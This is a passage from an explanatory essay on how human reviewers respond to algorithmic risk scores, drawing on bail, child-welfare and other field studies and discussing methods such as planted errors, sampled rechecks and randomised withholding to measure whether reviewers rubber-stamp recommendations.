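| Agreement when the algorithm recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
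| Agreement when it recommended a signature bond | 85.1% | 88.6% |

The judge's decisions matched the algorithm's recommendations 75.5% of the time when the judge saw the printout and 69.9% of the time when the judge did not, so the printout accounts for only about six points of the agreement. Reporting only the 75.5% would have made it look as if the judge followed the algorithm three times in four. Seeing the printout made the judge more likely to demand cash bail when the algorithm recommended it and less likely to do so otherwise, so the overall share of signature bonds hardly changed.

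It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved. The records show when a person given a signature bond then committed a crime, which makes the bond a mistake. But no record can show whether cash bail was a mistake, because that depends on whether the person would have committed a crime on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and the lender has the same problem with the applicants it refuses.

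Ben-Michael and colleagues use the randomisation to avoid this problem. Because the case number determined who got a printout, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. If the judge gave signature bonds to more of these people in one group, that group had fewer of them left to receive cash bail. The counts that Imai and colleagues published for new crimes show how this works.

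| | Recommendation withheld | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

With the recommendation, signature bonds followed by a crime fell by 1.1 percentage points. Signature bonds followed by no crime rose by 0.7 points, so unnecessary cash bail must have fallen by about 0.7 points. In total, mistakes fell by about 1.7 points (calculated before rounding). The groups were small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 9 points fewer mistakes to more than 5 points more. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used slightly updated data and adjusted for the details of each case, found no significant improvement for new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates, though they could have missed an improvement of a few points.

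The method also assumes that the printout affected defendants only through the judge's decision. If the judge had told them that a computer had rated them dangerous, some might have behaved differently for that reason.

### The algorithm without a judge

The court never let the algorithm decide by itself, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could still calculate limits on how well it would have done. When the judge and the algorithm choose the same bail, they are right or wrong together, so only their disagreements affect the comparison. In 195 of the 943 cases without a printout, the judge gave a signature bond where the algorithm recommended cash bail, and the outcomes are on record. In another 89, the judge demanded cash bail where the algorithm recommended a signature bond. How signature bonds would have turned out in those cases is unknown, so the researchers calculated the comparison for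 the most and least favourable possible outcomes.

For violent crime, the limits are narrow enough to show whether the judge or the algorithm made more mistakes. About 5% of signature bonds without a printout ended in a violent crime (36 of 705). If the rate were twice as high among the 195, the judge would have been wrong in about 20 of them and the algorithm in about 175. Even if the judge was also wrong in all 89 unknown cases, the judge would have made about 109 mistakes, still fewer than the algorithm's 175.

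Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the algorithm alone would have imposed much more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. They also gave the algorithm's inputs to Llama 3, a language model that anyone can download, and its decisions were harsher than the judge's too.

This doesn't show that the judge could predict crime better than the scores. The algorithm recommended cash bail in 36% of cases and the judge demanded it in 25%, so much of the difference may come from where local officials set the cut-off. In signal detection terms, the algorithm may have had a poor criterion but a good d′. The analysis also covers only about 40% of the trial's cases.

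The trial's results match the laboratory results in one respect. When Fogliato and colleagues showed online participants a model's estimate of re-arrest, the participants' yes-or-no predictions hardly improved, and the judge's bail decisions in the trial hardly improved either.

The results differ on whether people do better than the algorithm. In online experiments on re-arrest, such as those by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people who saw a risk score generally predicted better than people who didn't, but worse than the score alone. In the trial, the judge did better than the algorithm's recommendations. Online participants usually read a short description containing little that the algorithm lacked, while the judge had a police officer's account and sometimes heard from lawyers. The standards also differ, because the experiments score predictions, while the trial evaluates a recommendation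 that depends on local policy as well as on a prediction.

A later trial would make it easier to find out which difference matters. *Triage Score* (2026) describes an experiment with the same algorithm in four Utah counties, where judges made the first bail decision from files alone. The researchers could see everything the judge saw: the charges, the police affidavit, any criminal history search, and the scores, if the trial provided them. An experimenter could give the same files to other judges or to law students and compare their answers with the decisions made on the job. Files copied from Dane County would lack whatever the lawyers had said aloud.

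### When the recommendation changes and the risk score doesn't

Kentucky's courts provide a test of how a recommendation affects judges who already have the risk score. The state's algorithm gave each defendant 0 to 24 points. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail*, 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. In June 2011, a new policy recommended against money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could already see the risk level before then, and the calculation of the score did not change.

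*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared defendants just below 14 points with those just above, before and after the change. Other things also differed at that boundary in both periods, so any additional gap after June 2011 should come from the new policy. Lenient bail became about 40% more common for defendants just below the boundary.

The policy also told judges to consider the risk level, so some of that increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored it. Albright estimated how often judges had ignored the level by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. Before the policy, judges had apparently used the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright concluded that the recommendation itself raised lenient bail by 30% to 40% in cases near the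 line. A judge who had been lenient in 30 out of 100 such cases would then be lenient in 39 to 42.

The recommendation also affected defendants who were obviously low risk. Among people charged with misdemeanours who had no pending cases, convictions or other risk factors, the rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points. A judge would have learned very little about these people from a "low risk" label.

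Albright argues that a visible mistake harms a judge less if the judge followed a recommendation, since the judge can share the blame with whoever designed it. The evidence fits this explanation, though judges might also have treated the policy as a sign of what senior court officials wanted. Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan specialists also changed their decisions when a label replaced a score, so presentation mattered in both the laboratory and the court. But the specialists had no reason to fear blame and apparently followed the label because they had been giving the score too little weight. A lender that tested its labels on anonymous participants might therefore underestimate how strongly a loan officer who answers to a manager would respond to "refuse".

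Public pressure can also change how often a judge agrees with an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial changed little, so following the algorithm more often didn't clearly improve the judges' decisions. Paying experimental participants more for correct answers doesn't recreate that pressure, because voters may punish a judge for one notorious release and overlook many unnecessary detentions.

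Risk scores and decisions may also agree because a judge decided first and then cited a score that fit. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts, who described using risk scores selectively to justify harsher conditions. A judge who had already decided to detain someone could mention the score only if it was high. The court's records would then contain many cases in which the score and the decision matched, though the score had not affected the decision.

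Esthappan also cites a national survey in which 79% of judges said they always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendations. The Dane County judge could have said the same, even about the cases without a printout. Asking reviewers how often they agree with a system is therefore a poor way to find out whether it influences them.

### Wrong scores in child protection

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault caused something close to planted errors in real work. Child-welfare hotline staff there decide which reports to investigate using a score from 1 to 20 that predicts serious trouble for the child. If the predicted risk of removal from home is high enough, the screen displays "mandatory", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. For some time after the county introduced the tool in August 2016, database queries wrongly returned zeros for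 parts of a family's history, so some displayed scores were wrong.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers did. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Workers investigated 66% of all cases labelled "mandatory", but only 57% of those that should not have had the label. They therefore caught 43% of the wrong labels and must have rejected somewhat below 34% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of at least 0.24. The used-car buyers in the laboratory had values between 0.24 and 0.38, so the workers may have been no better at recognising a wrong "mandatory" label than the buyers were at their own task.

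Workers did much better when the score was too low. Among cases that should have been labelled "mandatory", they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of cases with underestimated scores and about 30% of the others. These seem to have been good decisions, because after visiting, social workers opened a case or provided services for more than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores in this range, compared with 15% of the others.

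This seems to conflict with Patterson and Kunar's laboratory finding that participants missed more cancers when a detection aid failed to flag them. But the hotline workers had advantages that those participants lacked. They had done the job before the tool existed, and they heard the allegation. The county's records also still held the correct family history, so a worker could open another screen and find the errors caused by the fault. A score that was wrong because the records themselves were misleading would have been harder to catch.

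The workers may not have noticed the errors. Someone who judged each report from the call and the records, without looking at the score, would also have investigated the underestimated families more often. The workers as a group did use the tool, since they investigated 71% of "mandatory" cases after its introduction, compared with 58% of similar cases before. But the data don't show whether any worker saw a score of 6, realised it was wrong and overruled it. A simulated task could settle this by asking workers for their own estimate before displaying the score.

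A worker who disagrees with the score is also not always rejecting it. The score predicts long-term risk, but the worker has to decide whether an investigation is appropriate. A worker may believe that a family's risk is high and still decide against a visit because the caller described nothing that the law counts as abuse.

### A tool that helped without winning more agreement

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool, covering 4,681 children over 17 months in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. For about half of the families, they could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would later remove the child. They didn't have to use the score, but they recorded it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

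Children whose families were in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a little over a tenth of the difference between children whom the authorities removed from home during the trial and those they did not remove. The evidence for this fall is fairly thin (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not the method of combining them.

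The Colorado teams investigated the same share of families with and without scores. They didn't investigate more of the children with high scores, but they did investigate more of those who later turned out to have suffered harm. An experimenter who measured only whether high scores led to investigations would have concluded that the tool was useless, even though it improved outcomes. In Dane County, by contrast, the recommendation raised agreement without clearly improving decisions.

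Grimon and Mills base their explanation partly on the teams' notes. When the score was available, teams paid more attention in their discussions to matters the algorithm did not cover, such as family structure and recent changes at home. The score summarised a long history that someone would otherwise have had to look up, which left more time for the new allegation. A simulated task with a prepared file would probably miss this benefit, because participants would not have to look up the history anyway.

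The researchers also estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone, which matches the court trial but not the typical online experiment. Grimon and Mills doubt that online experiments such as Green and Chen's, or medical trials that use old cases, carry over to complicated social services. Results from real trials may not carry over to other settings either. The Dane County results cover one judge deciding alone, and the Colorado results cover teams with about 170 workers in total, so neither trial provides much evidence about a lone hotline worker or a panel of judges.

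### What else the Spanish police would need to know

Spanish police officers followed VioGén's risk recommendations in 95% of cases, but that figure doesn't show how often they would have reached the same assessment without the system. The Dane County researchers knew how often the judge would have matched the algorithm anyway. If Spanish officers would reach VioGén's assessment 93% of the time without seeing it, the system would be changing very few assessments, and the 95% would mostly reflect shared judgment. If they would reach it only 60% of the time, the system would be changing at least 35% of assessments.

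Even a change in 35% of cases could be warranted if the system was right and the officers had been wrong. This is unusually difficult to check in domestic violence cases. If officers accept a "high risk" assessment and protect the woman, an attack may never happen, and the record would then look the same as if the assessment had been mistaken.

A simulated task could distinguish careful officers from careless ones, but it would have to reproduce the interview with the victim as well as the form, because the interview might give an officer information the system doesn't have. A task built only from completed forms could make good officers look like rubber-stampers.

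### Mammograms in the laboratory and the clinic

In radiology, a test can use the same images that clinicians see at work, so that different images can't explain different results. In the mammography experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, the miss rate still differed between the test and the clinic, probably in large part because cancers were far rarer in the clinic.

Laboratory scores that overstate how many errors people catch at work can still be useful if they rank people correctly. Suppose reviewer A catches 30% of errors in the test and 15% at work, while reviewer B catches 60% and 35%. A lender couldn't predict the number of missed errors from the test, but it would correctly choose B for the job. If B instead caught 12% at work, because B reads quickly when nobody is watching, the test would lead the lender to choose the wrong reviewer. An average for the whole group doesn't show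 whether the ranking holds. To find out, a hospital, for example, would have to compare each radiologist's test score with their clinical record, over enough cancers to give a stable figure for each radiologist.

### Planting errors in live work

An employer can test reviewers on the job by adding errors to their ordinary work. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of guns or knives into X-rays of real passengers' bags. The software reveals which threats are artificial only afterwards. This method preserves the queue, the noise and the length of the shift, which laboratory tests usually leave out.

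The lender could do the same with invented applications. It should not plant wrong verdicts on real ones, because an officer might accept them and an applicant would lose a loan. The danger is worse in child protection, and De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a randomised trial of the errors they studied would be unethical. If the lender uses real files, it needs a second check that stops every planted error before it takes effect.

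Measuring a catch rate with invented applications also takes time. If B reviews 100 files a day and one of them contains a planted error, B will take about five months to see 100 planted errors. A catch rate of 60% would then have a confidence interval from roughly 50% to 70%. Planting more errors each day would be faster but would make errors more common than they really are. If there is already one natural error per 100 files, even one planted error a day doubles the error rate that B experiences.

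Officers may also learn to recognise the invented applicants, perhaps because their payslips all come from the same template. They would then catch the planted errors but still miss the natural ones. Telling officers after each planted error whether they caught it can also change how readily they reject.

### Checking a sample of accepted cases

A lender can look for rubber-stamping without planting errors by having a senior officer review a random sample of the cases where B accepted the system's verdict. This is the most direct method, because any errors B missed are among those cases. The senior officer shouldn't know B's answer or the system's verdict, since either could influence the second opinion.

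When errors are rare, however, the sample has to be large. In the earlier example of 1,000 files with ten wrong verdicts, B rejected about 31 verdicts and accepted 969, four of them wrong. Checking all 31 rejections takes little work and confirms B's six catches. But a random sample of 200 accepted cases has about a 40% chance of containing none of the four missed errors, in which case the lender would put B's catch rate at 100%. If the sample contained one of them, the lender would estimate that B had missed about five and put the catch rate at 55%. With two, the estimate would fall to 38%. The lender can get a more precise estimate from the same number of checks by sampling more heavily from the kinds of file where the system often fails, as long as it corrects for this when calculating the overall rate.

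Reviewers may change their decisions when they know that somebody will check them. Tennis offers an unusually clear example because cameras record where the ball landed, leaving little room for argument about whether a call was right. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) compared officials' calls in 109 matches without video review with those in 589 matches where players could challenge a call.

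With review, officials called more close balls "in". Mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points for balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, and mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls up to 20 millimetres inside it. The overall error rate within 100 millimetres of the line was 1.1 points lower, which could be due to chance. Review apparently changed the officials' threshold for calling a ball "out" more than it changed their accuracy. A likely reason is that an "out" call is more awkward to reverse than an "in" call, because it has already stopped the rally and the umpire must decide whether to replay the point.

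Tournaments didn't adopt review at random, so other differences between the matches may explain part of the change. The lender should still expect a similar effect. If it rechecks only accepted verdicts, an officer can lower the chance of being caught in a mistake by rejecting more of them, and some good verdicts will be rejected. Sampling both acceptances and rejections removes that incentive, though rechecking the rejections gives the senior officer more work.

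### Withholding the output at random

The Dane County and Colorado trials used random withholding. This method lets researchers compare what reviewers do with and without the system on comparable cases, and it requires no planted errors. The drawback is that some people go without a tool that may help them, while others are exposed to one that may be harmful. If the Colorado estimates are right, children in the group without scores suffered injuries that the tool could have prevented.

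A trial can also be slow. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that Dane County would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020. The Dane County Community Justice Council heard the trial's results in January 2024, according to its *2024 Year in Review*. By then, the county had used the tool for all eligible defendants for four years without knowing whether it helped. Detecting small improvements also requires many cases. The court would have needed around 25,000 cases to reduce the uncertainty in the Dane County comparison of new crimes from about 7 percentage points either way to 2.

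A reviewer who sees the output in half of the cases may learn from it and apply the lesson to the rest. A judge might notice that the algorithm gives great weight to missed court dates and start doing the same in every case. Both groups of decisions would improve, and the trial would find no difference. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges on the Dane County cases to examine how biases in their responses can change the estimated effect. The lender could avoid this problem by giving the system to only some officers, but it would then need many officers, because two of them can differ as much as A and B.

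The unit of randomisation matters when the same person can appear in a trial more than once. Grimon and Mills kept each child in the same group throughout the trial, since a family reported several times would otherwise probably have ended up with a score at some point. Defendants in the Utah trial also stayed in the same group. A lender should likewise randomise applicants rather than applications, so that someone who reapplies after a refusal stays in the same group.

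### Watching the work for longer

An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't show whether reviewers stop paying attention after six months. Esthappan cites research in Kentucky in which judges' use of risk assessments rose sharply and then, as official support for the tool faded, fell just as sharply. A study that ended during the rise would have exaggerated the tool's lasting influence, and one that began after the fall might have missed its earlier influence. Judges' behavior before elections shows that agreement can also change for a few weeks and then change back.

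The lender can monitor its officers cheaply by recording how often they reject a verdict, how long they spend on a file and whether they open the payslip. These records can show that officers have stopped checking, but not how many errors they miss, so they work best alongside a second review of sampled cases. If officers learn that the lender counts opened payslips, some will also start opening every one without reading it.

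If B's rejections fall from 3% to 1% in a year, B may have become careless, or a software update may have removed most of the errors. The lender can find out which by having B review the same set of old files, mixed in with new ones, at the beginning and end of the year. If B rejects the same wrong verdicts both times, the system has probably changed. This test works only if B has forgotten the files by the end of the year and can't recognise them from their dates.
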